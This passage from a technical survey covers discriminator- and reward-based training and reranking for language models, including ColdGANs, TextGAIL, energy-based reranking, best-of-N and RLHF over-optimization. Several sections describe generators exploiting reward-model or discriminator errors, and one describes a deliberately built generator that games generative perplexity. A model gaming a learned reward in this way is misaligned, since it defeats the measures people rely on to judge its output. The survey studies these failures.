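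Lowering the temperature introduces a bias because it sharpens the distribution of each token separately, which reduces variety at the start of a sentence more than sharpening the distribution over whole sentences would. Caccia and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with two other ways of trading variety for quality. One was a form of beam search, which keeps the most probable unfinished sentences at each step. The other discarded finished sentences to which the generator assigned low probability. The GAN still did worse than the likelihood model. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) also found that likelihood training did best on measures that combine quality and variety.

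Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias was a smaller problem than the difficulty of adversarial training with discrete tokens. They argued that if exposure bias were the main cause of poor text, likelihood training should have done worst on the longer news sentences, but it still outperformed the GANs there. The result shows that other weaknesses of the GANs outweighed any benefit of training on their own output. It is weak evidence about exposure bias in longer texts, because these sentences had at most 50 tokens, and Arora and colleagues later measured clear effects over 512 tokens.

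### The same flaws in diffusion models

A similar problem has arisen with diffusion language models, which start from masked or random tokens and revise many positions at once. The exact probability such a model assigns to a text is usually impractical to compute, so researchers often report generative perplexity, another name for the language model score. *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) shows that small temperature changes can reverse the ranking of three such models. If entropy per token falls by 0.3 while the distance from the reference distribution stays the same, generative perplexity falls by 26%. The paper recommends comparing curves across temperatures, as Caccia and colleagues did.

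Some evaluations measure variety by how evenly each text uses its vocabulary, which does not show whether the texts differ from each other. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, built a generator that always repeats the same list of the 400 most common tokens. Its generative perplexity is 19.6, slightly better than the 20.7 of a diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters, and it scores higher than real text on the vocabulary measure. The generator scores 0.004 on MAUVE, which compares the distributions of real and generated text, while the diffusion model scores 0.896, where 1 is best.

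### A GAN without likelihood pretraining

The best GANs in these comparisons stayed close to their likelihood-trained starting points, so the results did not show what adversarial training could achieve by itself. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tested this more directly with ScratchGAN, which they trained without a likelihood stage.

ScratchGAN did slightly better than likelihood training on the Fréchet distance for both news and Wikipedia sentences, but its language model scores were worse over a range of temperatures. Its perplexity on unseen news was 154, compared with 42 for the likelihood-trained model. It copied fewer long word sequences from the training data than the likelihood-trained model did, but its sentences were often ungrammatical, as in "We do not go the Blues because that I spent in ten months".

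ScratchGAN's advantage on the Fréchet distance is weak evidence because de Masson d'Autume and colleagues selected its best version by that measure, but selected the likelihood-trained model by perplexity. The Fréchet distance is also less sensitive to word order, where ScratchGAN is weak. ScratchGAN greatly narrowed the gap with likelihood training, but the results did not show that an adversarial reward was better.

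### ColdGANs

In *ColdGANs*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) started both the generator and the discriminator from a 60-million-parameter version of T5, a pretrained model that reads one text and writes another. They suspected that ordinary sampling was part of the problem, because a long enough sampled text will almost certainly contain some very improbable tokens.

They tested this on news summaries. A discriminator trained on summaries sampled at a temperature of 1 gave other summaries sampled that way a 23% probability of being human-written. But it gave 76% to summaries made by always choosing the top token, almost the same as the 79% it gave to real ones. It was therefore least reliable on the texts to which the generator assigned the highest probability, which are the ones users normally see. A discriminator trained on top-token summaries made the opposite mistake and accepted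 summaries sampled at a temperature of 1 as human-written.

ColdGANs therefore sample the training texts more cautiously. In the best version, 90% come from nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of top tokens that holds most of the probability. The rest come from sampling at a temperature of 0.2. The discriminator trains on the same kind of text. Each update then weights a text x by

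w(x) = q(x) / q′(x)

where q is the generator's normal distribution and q′ is the cautious one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, so their weights are 0.85 and 3.4. With a given discriminator, the average update is then the same as with ordinary sampling. Any benefit must come from less noise in the updates or from training the discriminator on more relevant texts. Scialom and colleagues limited the weights to 5 and added a correction to keep the average right. The reward was 1 if the discriminator judged a text to be human and 0 otherwise.

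They tested the method on news summaries and on writing questions about a passage. BART is a larger pretrained model, with 400 million parameters.

| Model and training | Questions, BLEU-4 | Summaries, BLEU-4 | Summaries, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, likelihood | 19.65 | 15.94 | 40.37 |
| T5, GAN with ordinary sampling | 18.84 | 13.23 | 36.42 |
| T5, ColdGAN | 20.55 | 16.86 | 40.61 |
| BART, likelihood | 22.68 | 17.87 | 40.90 |
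| BART, ColdGAN | 23.05 | 18.17 | 41.12 |

The ordinary GAN did worse than likelihood training, as in earlier studies, even though both of its networks had extensive pretraining. The ColdGAN did better, and its advantage on questions grew with length, which Scialom and colleagues cautiously took as a sign that it reduced exposure bias. When generating news sentences without an input, a ColdGAN beat likelihood training over the whole temperature curve. The researchers believed no GAN had done this before, but they measured it only with BLEU and Self-BLEU.

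Three judges rated questions from the BART models on a scale from 1 to 5. ColdGAN's adversarial reward raised fluency from 3.80 to 4.36, above the 3.66 for human-written questions. Relevance hardly changed, and the score for whether the passage answered the question fell slightly, from 4.11 to 4.01.

Samples from a replay buffer made up 1% of the discriminator's generated examples. Removing the buffer lowered BLEU-4 by only 0.03 on questions and 0.14 on summaries, so forgetting seems to have been a minor problem here.

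### TextGAIL

Wu, Li and Yu (2020), in *TextGAIL*, adapted generative adversarial imitation learning to text. The generator was the smallest GPT-2, and the discriminator was RoBERTa, a pretrained network of similar size that reads text but does not generate it. Training has four steps:

1. The generator trains by maximum likelihood on part of the data.
2. The generator writes a text for each prompt. The discriminator receives this text together with the human text for the same prompt, scores both and turns the scores into two probabilities with a softmax. It learns to give the human text the higher probability, and the generated text's probability is its reward.
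3. Human texts join the generated ones in the generator's update. They make up 30% of the examples at first and fewer later, and each gets a constant reward of 2.
4. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the generator. PPO is a policy gradient method that removes the incentive to change a text's probability by more than a set proportion in one update.

The discriminator is contrastive because it compares two texts instead of judging one alone. Giving human texts a constant reward resembles adding some likelihood training.

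Wu and colleagues compared TextGAIL with GPT-2 fine-tuned by likelihood training. For the human evaluation, they sampled the likelihood-trained model at a temperature of 0.8 with nucleus sampling because they had found this improved its text. Each task had 500 judgments.

| Task | TextGAIL preferred | Likelihood preferred | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions, without an input | 31.2% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
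| News sentences, without an input | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Sentences containing three given words | 59.6% | 34.6% | 5.8% |
| Endings for short stories | 60.5% | 23.4% | 16.1% |

The differences were statistically significant only on the last two tasks, where the model had an input. TextGAIL also did better on automatic measures of quality and variety on both tasks. An input makes the comparison between human and generated text more informative, because the discriminator can check whether a text fits the input. Without an input, the two texts are about unrelated things.

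Wu and colleagues then removed components one at a time on the three-word task, where the full system's perplexity was 14.9. Without human texts in the update, perplexity rose to 132.6. Without PPO, training diverged, as it did when they applied SeqGAN's method to the same pretrained generator. When the discriminator judged single texts or was not pretrained, training remained stable but BLEU fell below that of likelihood training. The gain over likelihood training therefore depended on a better discriminator, and stability depended on limiting the updates and continuing to learn from human text.

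They also tested the discriminator on a task it had not been trained for, choosing the sensible one of two story endings. It was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the likelihood-trained generator when it chose the ending it assigned a higher probability. A discriminator without pretraining scored 51.2%, about the same as guessing. TextGAIL's reward therefore contained information about whether a story made sense, and most of that information came from RoBERTa's pretraining.

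But a new classifier could still distinguish TextGAIL's text from human text with 77% accuracy, compared with 94% for the likelihood-trained model's text and 50% for random guessing. The new classifier was also a RoBERTa model, so it may miss the same flaws as the first discriminator and understate the remaining difference.

### What the comparisons covered

Semeniuta et al., Tevet et al. and Caccia et al. mainly tested small recurrent networks that wrote single sentences or short stretches of text without any input. That task requires variety as well as quality, which favors likelihood training. Variety matters less when a user wants one good summary or answer. Semeniuta et al. left captioning and translation for later work.

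ColdGANs and TextGAIL showed that an adversarial reward could improve a pretrained model, especially when the model was given an input to work from. Both used short texts and models with at most a few hundred million parameters. Nobody in this period tested discriminator-based rewards on outputs of thousands of tokens, or on mathematical problems where a program can check the answer. The ColdGAN results also raised doubts about whether larger models would benefit as much. The gain in BLEU-4 fell from 0.90 with T5 to 0.37 with the stronger BART on question generation, and from 0.92 to 0.30 on summarization.

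## Discriminators that rerank text instead of training the generator, 2018 onwards

ColdGANs and TextGAIL used a discriminator's score to update the generator's weights. Starting in 2018, other researchers used the score to choose among complete or partial texts from the generator. The generator was an ordinary likelihood-trained language model, and most of these systems kept its weights fixed. Choosing a text requires no gradient through its tokens, and when the generator is fixed, the discriminator's task doesn't change during training.

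### The residual energy-based model

Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, put this idea into a formula. An energy-based model gives each text a number, its energy, and makes texts with low energy more probable. Theirs corrects an existing language model:

P(x) = P_LM(x) · exp(−E(x)) / Z

P_LM is the language model, E is a second network that reads the whole text, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The model is called residual because E only has to learn what the language model gets wrong. The formula matches the optimum under a KL penalty from the first section, with −E as the reward and β = 1. Reinforcement learning would train a generator to approximate this distribution, but Deng and colleagues left the language model unchanged and sampled from the corrected distribution.

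Nobody can compute Z. With a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and continuations of 40 tokens, it is a sum over about 10¹⁸⁸ texts. Maximum likelihood training would need samples from P, which are also impractical to obtain. Deng and colleagues instead used noise contrastive estimation, which turns the problem into classification. The network learns to tell human text from "noise", which here means text written by the language model, by maximizing

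E_human[log σ(−E(x))] + E_LM[log σ(E(x))]

where σ is the sigmoid function. This is the usual discriminator objective with D(x) = σ(−E(x)), so the discriminator's log-odds are −E(x). An ideal discriminator's log-odds equal the log of the density ratio, and the best energy is therefore

E*(x) = −log [p(x) / P_LM(x)]

Substituting this into the first formula cancels P_LM and leaves p(x), the reference distribution, with Z equal to 1. The result requires unlimited data, a flexible enough network and a language model that gives nonzero probability to everything people write.

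### Resampling four candidates

The language model generates n candidate continuations, the energy network gives each one a score Eᵢ, and the program picks one at random with probability exp(−Eᵢ) / Σ exp(−Eⱼ). In this example with invented scores, the prompt is "When the rain stopped, the children" and the model writes four candidates.

| Candidate | D | Energy | exp(−E) | Chance of being picked |
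|---|---|---|---|---|
| ran out into the garden | 0.8 | −1.39 | 4.00 | 63.7% |
| went home for supper | 0.6 | −0.41 | 1.50 | 23.9% |
| were the rain's children | 0.4 | +0.41 | 0.67 | 10.6% |
| stopped the rain stopped | 0.1 | +2.20 | 0.11 | 1.8% |

The language model's own probabilities do not appear in the calculation, because the candidates it favors already turn up more often in the pool.

A small pool of candidates only partly corrects the generator. In the first section's two-text example, the generator produces A 20% of the time and people write it 80% of the time. Resampling produces A 52% of the time with four candidates and 75% with 16. The figure approaches 80% as the pool grows.

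Training the discriminator against a fixed language model removes a cause of many GAN failures, which is that the two networks keep adapting to each other. The best discriminator stays the same throughout training, and there are no older versions of the generator whose text it could forget how to detect. Even a discriminator that confidently rejects every candidate can be useful, because resampling depends only on the candidates' relative odds. If it scores four candidates 0.006, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001, their chances of being picked are about 50%, 25%, 17% and 8%, whereas a policy gradient with these scores as rewards would teach the generator almost nothing.

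### Perplexity and human ratings

Deng and colleagues gave their models 120 tokens of a news article or a novel and had them write the next 40. They compared the corrected model with its base and with a single language model about twice as large as the base. The energy networks were transformers. One read left to right, like a language model, and another started from RoBERTa and read in both directions. Lower perplexity is better, and the ranges reflect uncertainty about Z.

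| Model | News | Novels |
|---|---|---|
| Base language model, 203 million parameters | 17.57 | 18.29 |
| Larger language model, 408 million | 15.74 | 16.99 |
| Base plus left-to-right energy, 203 million more | 15.57–15.58 | 16.98–17.00 |
| Base plus RoBERTa energy, 355 million more | 13.97–14.00 | 15.33–15.36 |

The left-to-right network did about as well as an enlarged language model. The larger gain came from using context from both directions, which a language model cannot do while predicting the next token. RoBERTa was also trained on extra data, but a smaller bidirectional network without that data still reached 14.61–14.64 on news.

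These perplexities are estimates based on 100,000 samples, and the bounds are guaranteed only for very large samples. At the last token, where the exact value can be calculated, the estimates were close to it.

Raters compared continuations of 333 news passages. They favored the models with two-way energy networks over the ordinary language models for 56–60% of passages, and human text over the best energy-network model for 55%. They had no clear preference between the two ordinary language models, although the larger one's perplexity was almost two points lower.

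For each 40-token continuation in these ratings, the base model wrote 10,000 candidates, or 400,000 tokens in total. A pool of n candidates can make a text at most n times as probable as it is under the base model, because the text must first appear in the pool. On news, the drop in perplexity from 17.57 to about 14 means that the corrected model gives a typical human continuation roughly 9,000 times the base model's probability. A pool of a few dozen candidates could not raise the probability that much. If the gain per token stayed the same, a 400-token continuation would need about 10⁴⁰ candidates.

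Deng and colleagues also warned that the method depends on a strong base model. A weak one rarely generates text good enough to select, and its obvious flaws make the discriminator's task too easy. Because the loss treats human and generated text symmetrically, the discriminator can succeed by learning the simpler patterns of bad text. It then filters out the worst candidates but has learned little about which of the others are good.

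### Discriminators for particular faults

Two years earlier, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, had used four discriminators to improve a recurrent language model. They based them on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which ask speakers to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A continuation y of a text x gets the score

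log P_LM(y | x) + Σ λₖ sₖ(x, y)

where sₖ is the score from discriminator k and λₖ is its weight. Each discriminator learned from different examples:

- The repetition discriminator learned to separate human continuations from the language model's, using only how similar each word was to the words just before it.
- The entailment discriminator learned from over 940,000 labeled sentence pairs whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. It favored new sentences that did neither.
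- The relevance discriminator compared the true continuation with a human continuation of some other text.
- The style discriminator compared the word choice of human and generated continuations.

Holtzman and colleagues learned the weights by generating continuations and reducing the squared difference between the scores of the generated and human continuations. Reranking finished texts had given them too little variety to choose from, so they applied the discriminators during a beam search. At each step, the program extended each of ten unfinished texts with its ten most probable next words, scored the resulting 100 candidates and sampled ten to keep.

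Raters preferred the system's five-sentence continuations to the language model's by 47% to 32% for novels and 47% to 34% for hotel reviews. They preferred the system's continuations to SeqGAN's by 63% to 17% and 55% to 22%, respectively. For hotel reviews, they preferred the real text to the system's by 57% to 25%, but for novels they preferred the system's by 53% to 29%. Holtzman and colleagues noted that the real text from the novels was more surprising and often referred back to earlier parts of the book, which hurried raters may not have appreciated.

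On the reviews, Holtzman and colleagues also tested each discriminator alone against the language model. The repetition discriminator won by 50% to 27%, a wider margin than all four together. None of the other three improved overall quality. The comparison may overstate the discriminators' benefit, because the language model used ordinary beam search, which tends to produce repetitive text, while the full system sampled within its search.

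In *Discourse Understanding and Factual Consistency in Abstractive Summarization*, Gabriel, Bosselut and colleagues (2019) used discriminators to choose among finished texts. A version of GPT-2 generated 20 to 30 candidate abstracts from a scientific paper's introduction, and the program selected one by combining the generator's average log-probability with a discriminator's score. They tried four scores. The first was for whether the abstract covered parts such as background, method and result, and the second was for the order of those parts. The third estimated whether each pair of neighboring sentences belonged together, and the fourth was for whether important phrases also occurred in the introduction.

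On papers about language processing, choosing abstracts by the phrase check raised ROUGE-L only from 37.05 to 37.23, and choosing them by the sentence-pair score lowered it to 36.70. But raters preferred the abstracts chosen by the sentence-pair score to the generator's own choice by 31% to 25%, with ties in the remaining cases. They preferred those chosen by the phrase check by only 32% to 31%. The phrase check rewards copying, since a correct paraphrase of the introduction fails it.

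Most of these scores are not density ratios between human and generated text. The sentence-pair discriminator, for example, was trained only on human abstracts, with neighboring sentences as positive examples and separated sentences as negative ones. It can score coherence without training on the generator's output, but it has no information about other patterns in that output.

### Guiding the search

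A choice among finished texts comes too late if every candidate went wrong near the beginning. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminative Adversarial Search for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a discriminator to judge a summary after every token. At each step, their search keeps the ten extensions with the highest generator scores, then ranks them by

log P(y | x) + α · log D(x, y)

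where x is the article, y is the unfinished summary, and α sets the discriminator's influence. The discriminator could identify the source of a summary 65% of the time from its first token and 98% of the time after 140 tokens. It is therefore least reliable at the start, where a choice affects everything that follows.

The guided search produces summaries unlike those the discriminator was trained on, so Scialom and colleagues retrained the discriminator on these new summaries and repeated the process until retraining stopped helping. The discriminator trained on changing text, as in a GAN, but the generator's weights stayed fixed and the search could choose only among the generator's ten best extensions. The table shows results on news articles, obtained without the usual hand-written rules against repetition.

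| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU-1 | Difference from human length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 42.98 | 40.54 | 34.46 | 45.6 |
| Guided search | 42.90 | 40.05 | 35.69 | 29.8 |
| Guided search, retrained discriminator | 44.05 | 40.58 | 35.94 | 16.8 |

Guidance without retraining slightly lowered both ROUGE scores. With retraining, the summaries were much closer in length to human ones and scored at least as well on every measure, but no humans rated them.

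Giving the discriminator too much weight made the summaries worse. In tests with a smaller generator, BLEU-1 rose from 27.70 without guidance to 28.38 at α = 1, then fell to 24.26 at α = 5. But repetition and the share of new words kept moving closer to human levels. The search seems to have exploited features that the discriminator detects easily. Scialom and colleagues suggested another cause, that a strong discriminator leads the search to openings the generator cannot continue well. Retraining the discriminator reduced the drop, raising BLEU-1 at α = 5 to 27.47.

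A discriminator can also adapt a generator to new material without retraining the generator. Scialom and colleagues used a generator trained on news to summarize social media posts, training only the discriminator on the posts. ROUGE-1 rose from 18.76 to 19.76, and the difference in length from human summaries fell from 13.1 tokens to 2.7.

### Training on the results of the search

Guided search requires extra computation for every text. One solution is to train the generator on the search results so that it learns to write such texts without the search. *To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021) does this with SelfGAN, which uses likelihood training. The discriminator guides the search but never supplies a reward. As the generator improves, it gives the discriminator harder examples.

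Lamprier, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Cooperative Networks for Natural Language Generation*, argued that such a loop can be unstable if the discriminator alone determines the training texts. If the generator already matches human text, an ideal discriminator scores everything at ½. A target proportional to exp(D) then gives every possible text the same probability, so the generator would unlearn the language. They acknowledged that SelfGAN is not this extreme, since its generator preselects the candidates.

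Lamprier and colleagues' remedy is to include the previous generator in the target:

target(x) ∝ q_old(x) · D(x)

The new generator learns this target by maximum likelihood. In the two-text example, the generator starts with a probability of 0.2 for A, and an ideal discriminator scores A at 0.8 and B at 0.2. Multiplying each text's probability by its score gives 0.2 × 0.8 for A and 0.8 × 0.2 for B. These are equal, so the target is 0.5 for each text. Repeating the procedure raises A's probability to 0.68, 0.75 and 0.78, and it converges to the correct 0.8. At that point D is ½ for both texts and the target equals the current generator, so the generator stops changing.

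The discriminator and generator still take turns, but the generator no longer moves straight to whichever text scores highest. Lamprier and colleagues proved that the process converges to the reference distribution if both networks are ideal, and that each step brings the generator closer even if the discriminator is only better than chance by a certain measure. MaliGAN's weight of D/(1 − D) would reach 0.8 in a single step, but only with an accurate discriminator.

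Sampling from the target distribution is difficult, so the method draws texts from an easier distribution and reweights them, as in ColdGANs. One version finds most of these texts by tree search. Before choosing each token, it explores 50 paths and uses the discriminator's scores for unfinished texts instead of rollouts. All the models in the table started from the same small T5, trained by maximum likelihood.

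| Training | Questions, BLEU | Summaries, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 16.5 | 34.9 |
| GAN, ordinary sampling | 9.4 | 19.9 |
| SelfGAN | 17.2 | 36.7 |
| Cooperative, ordinary sampling | 16.5 | 34.9 |
| Cooperative, nucleus sampling | 17.5 | 37.0 |
| Cooperative, tree search | 18.0 | 37.1 |

Unlike the cooperative version in the fourth row, the GAN in the second row does not divide the weights by their sum; the two are otherwise the same. That division prevented the collapse but did not by itself improve on likelihood training. The gains came from training on better samples. On summaries, training with tree search took 32 hours, compared with 8 for nucleus sampling, and raised ROUGE-L by only 0.1. A version with three billion parameters scored much higher, at 21.8 and 43.8, but Lamprier and colleagues reported no likelihood-trained model of that size, so the discriminator's contribution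 there is unknown.

### Best-of-N selection

Current systems often use a simpler form of reranking called best-of-N. The language model writes N answers, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. The score usually comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, but it can also come from a discriminator. For instance, Cai and colleagues also use their critic to judge a tournament among a reasoning model's answers.

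Unlike resampling, best-of-N isn't designed to match the reference distribution. In the two-text example, it outputs A 59% of the time with four candidates and 97% with 16, compared with the correct 80%, and the share approaches 100% as N grows. A larger N also makes it more likely to select texts that the discriminator overrates. The first section's example included a nonsense text that the generator writes once in 100,000 samples and that the discriminator mistakenly scores highest. Best-of-16 outputs it 0.016% of the time, best-of-1,000 about 1% and best-of-100,000 about 63%. A small N therefore limits exploitation of the discriminator's errors in much the same way as a strong KL penalty.

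Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems, using a language model with three billion parameters. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. To counter this decline, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical answers, and subtracted its prediction error from each answer's score. This penalized unusual answers, for which the reward model is least reliable. Accuracy on the mathematics problems at N = 512 rose to 81.1%.

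Choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model worked almost as well as the combined score on the mathematics problems (80.3%) and better on the harder tasks (22.1% compared with 11.0%). The reward model in these tests was evidently poor, so the size of the decline may not carry over to better ones.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, proved that best-of-N can be optimal for choosing answers that win pairwise comparisons, provided that the reward model usually ranks pairs of typical answers correctly and N is well chosen. Performance can fall if N is too large. They also described a variant that limits how far the selected answers depart from the language model's usual output, and proved that its performance does not decline as N grows.

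Dai and Du treat best-of-N as a search for the answer with the lowest energy, and fine-tuning as a way to do the work of that search once, during training, instead of for every prompt. Reranking takes less compute if a model will answer few prompts or if the score may soon change. Training on the score takes less compute per answer for a model that answers millions of prompts.

### Energy-based language models in 2025 and 2026

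Recent energy-based language models apply scores at other stages of generation. According to the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), one diffusion language model uses an energy function, learned by noise contrastive estimation, to score the whole text at each revision step. *Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently* (2025) applies Deng and colleagues' formula to reasoning steps represented as vectors instead of words.

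Energy-Based Transformers build the energy into the language model, so they can rank their own candidates without a separate discriminator. *Energy-guided Recursive Model* (2026) reports a test in which choosing among eight candidate predictions by the model's own energy lowered perplexity by only 0.020%, from 44.189 to 44.180, while averaging the eight lowered it by 0.094%. The model had only 45 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

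## Adversarial training in preference optimization, 2023 onwards

Best-of-N selection leaves the generator unchanged, but developers of large language models also train generators on learned scores. These scores usually come from a reward model, which predicts what people prefer and often stays fixed while the generator trains. Since 2023, several groups have added adversarial training to this procedure, either by updating the reward model against the generator's output or by attacking the reward model before the generator trains.

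### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt, usually both written by the generator, and mark the better one.
2. A reward model R learns to predict these choices. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer x to answer y is 1 / (1 + exp(R(y) − R(x))). A reward gap of 1 therefore means a 73% preference, and a gap of 2 means 88%.
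3. Developers freeze the reward model and train the generator to maximize R minus a KL penalty. The ideal result is the starting model reweighted by the exponentiated reward, as derived in the first section.

A discriminator can train with the same loss as a reward model. If the preferred texts are all reference texts and the rejected ones all come from the generator, the ideal score is the log of the reference-to-generator density ratio plus a constant, so it indicates where a text probably came from. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B nine times in ten, and A makes up 20% of the reference answers and 50% of the generator's, with B making up the rest. An ideal reward model scores A 2.2 points above B, but an ideal discriminator scores it 1.4 points below because A is more common in the generator's answers than in the reference answers.

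A discriminator has to be updated as the generator changes, but a perfect reward model could stay fixed, because people's preference for one answer over another doesn't depend on the generator. A reward model can also score an answer above everything in the reference collection, whereas an ideal discriminator provides no further training signal once the generator matches that collection.

### How GRPO amplifies small differences

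RLHF traditionally used PPO, which requires a second network to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which instead compares several answers to the same prompt. Besides subtracting the group's average reward as a baseline, it divides by the standard deviation, so answer i with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

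GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the size of each update and usually adds a KL penalty.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. In the table, the scores in the second row are 100 times closer together than those in the first, but the advantages are identical.

| Rewards of four answers | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 | +1.10, +0.73, −0.37, −1.46 |
| 0.503, 0.502, 0.499, 0.496 | +1.10, +0.73, −0.37, −1.46 |
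| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0.501, 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

This helps when a dominant discriminator scores every answer near zero but still ranks them correctly, and does harm when the ranking is spurious. The third row could come from a verifier that found one correct answer among four. The fourth row could come from a discriminator that slightly favors answers that end in a period, and the generator would then learn to add the period as strongly as it would learn to be correct.

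Normalization also keeps the updates from shrinking as the generator approaches the reference distribution, even when the remaining differences are mostly noise. Cai and colleagues dropped the division step in this normalization when they trained their reasoning model.

### Over-optimizing a frozen reward model

A frozen reward model becomes unreliable as the generator moves away from the answers that people compared. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized generators against these smaller models, and tracked the gold model's score.

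The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b as fitted constants, the gold score followed

best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

By these formulas, best-of-N loses its entire gain when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula on up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons to train them on reduced the problem. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence and acted much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

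Over-optimization can occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the formula for the KL-regularized optimum to express the reward as β · log[q(x)/π₀(x)] plus a constant, where q is the generator and π₀ the starting model. The constant cancels when DPO compares two answers, so the generator can train on the comparisons directly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimization formula from reinforcement learning also describes DPO and similar methods when GPT-4-judged win rates replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimization.

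Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a generator can usefully move for a given amount of preference data. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they proved that the gain is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of the rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further offers no guaranteed benefit and risks over-optimization, so K should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

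In experiments with M = 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the square root of log M closely fitted the best gold scores of the smallest reward model (R² = 0.992). Log M fitted almost as well (0.990) and linear growth in M fitted poorly (0.571), so the results support slow growth more clearly than they support its exact form. A 500-fold increase in data raises the square root of log M by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they have not tested the law on a generator trained by reinforcement learning.

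### Retraining on new comparisons

Developers can retrain the reward model on comparisons of the generator's latest answers. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that a and b stay constant and that distances add up over rounds. Under these assumptions, splitting a total distance d into k rounds adds b · d · log k to the gold score. At the distance where the gold score peaks in a single round, four rounds would give 2.4 times the gain of one.

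Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, 2025) ran four such rounds with a small generator, again using a larger reward model in place of people. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After retraining, the score stayed positive at high divergences if each round restarted from the original generator. The best results came from training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds, which has a similar purpose to a replay buffer.

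Improvement slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four. A generator that continued from the previous round's weights often could not recover from early over-optimization, even with a retrained reward model. Wolf and colleagues attributed this partly to a loss of variety in the generator's output.

### Adversarial Preference Optimization

New comparisons require human work in every round. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced APO, which uses the generator's own answers as negative examples instead. The reward model R and the generator q play the game

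min over R, max over q: E_q[R(x)] − E_gold[R(x)]

E_gold is an average over high-quality "golden" answers. Without limits, R would act purely as a critic of where a text came from. One KL constraint keeps the generator near its starting model, and another keeps the reward model's predictions close to recorded human preferences. In practice, a round has three steps:

1. The generator answers 20,000 prompts for which GPT-4 has written golden answers.
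2. A new reward model trains on two sets of pairs, the golden and generated answers and the original human comparisons. The second set has an adjustable weight.
3. The generator writes four answers to each of 66,000 other prompts. The reward model scores them, and the generator trains on the scored answers.

The researchers tested three methods for the last step on a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2. Rejection sampling trains only on the best of the four answers, while RRHF and DPO also use the lower-scoring ones. A separate reward model, trained on the full set of human comparisons, scored the results.

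| Training method | Ordinary reward model | APO reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 1.231 | 1.267 |
| RRHF | 1.746 | 1.813 |
| DPO | 1.921 | 2.085 |

The generator scored 0.989 before this training and 1.696 when it trained directly on the golden answers. Human judges and GPT-4 also favored the APO versions.

These results cover a single round, so the reward model had trained only against the original generator. It had also trained on 20,000 GPT-4 answers that were not used to train the ordinary reward model, so the gains may come more from the extra data than from adversarial training. A three-round test with rejection sampling is better evidence for alternating updates, because APO's advantage grew with each round.

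The ordinary reward model predicted 63.0% of human choices on test data, and APO reward models predicted 66.7–67.6%. An APO reward model trained without the human comparisons predicted only 56.6%, which the researchers considered too poor for training a generator. Updating one reward model from round to round, instead of training a new one each time, made its probabilities less reliable, and this approach failed in the third round.

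The method still needs golden answers, which cost more than comparisons if people write them. The experiments also did not include PPO or other methods that sample new answers throughout training. These methods would optimize against the reward model more continuously.

### SPIN: the generator as its own discriminator

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng et al., 2024) introduced SPIN, a method that needs no separate discriminator. The old version of the model answers prompts that are paired with reference answers. The new version learns to distinguish the reference answers from the old version's answers, then takes the old version's place in the next round.

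If f is the discriminator's score and λ is the price of moving away from the old model, the same step as in DPO gives

f(x) = λ · log[q_new(x) / q_old(x)]

plus a constant that cancels in comparisons. Improving the discriminator therefore means changing the generator's own probabilities. For a reference answer x and an old answer y, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−[f(x) − f(y)]))

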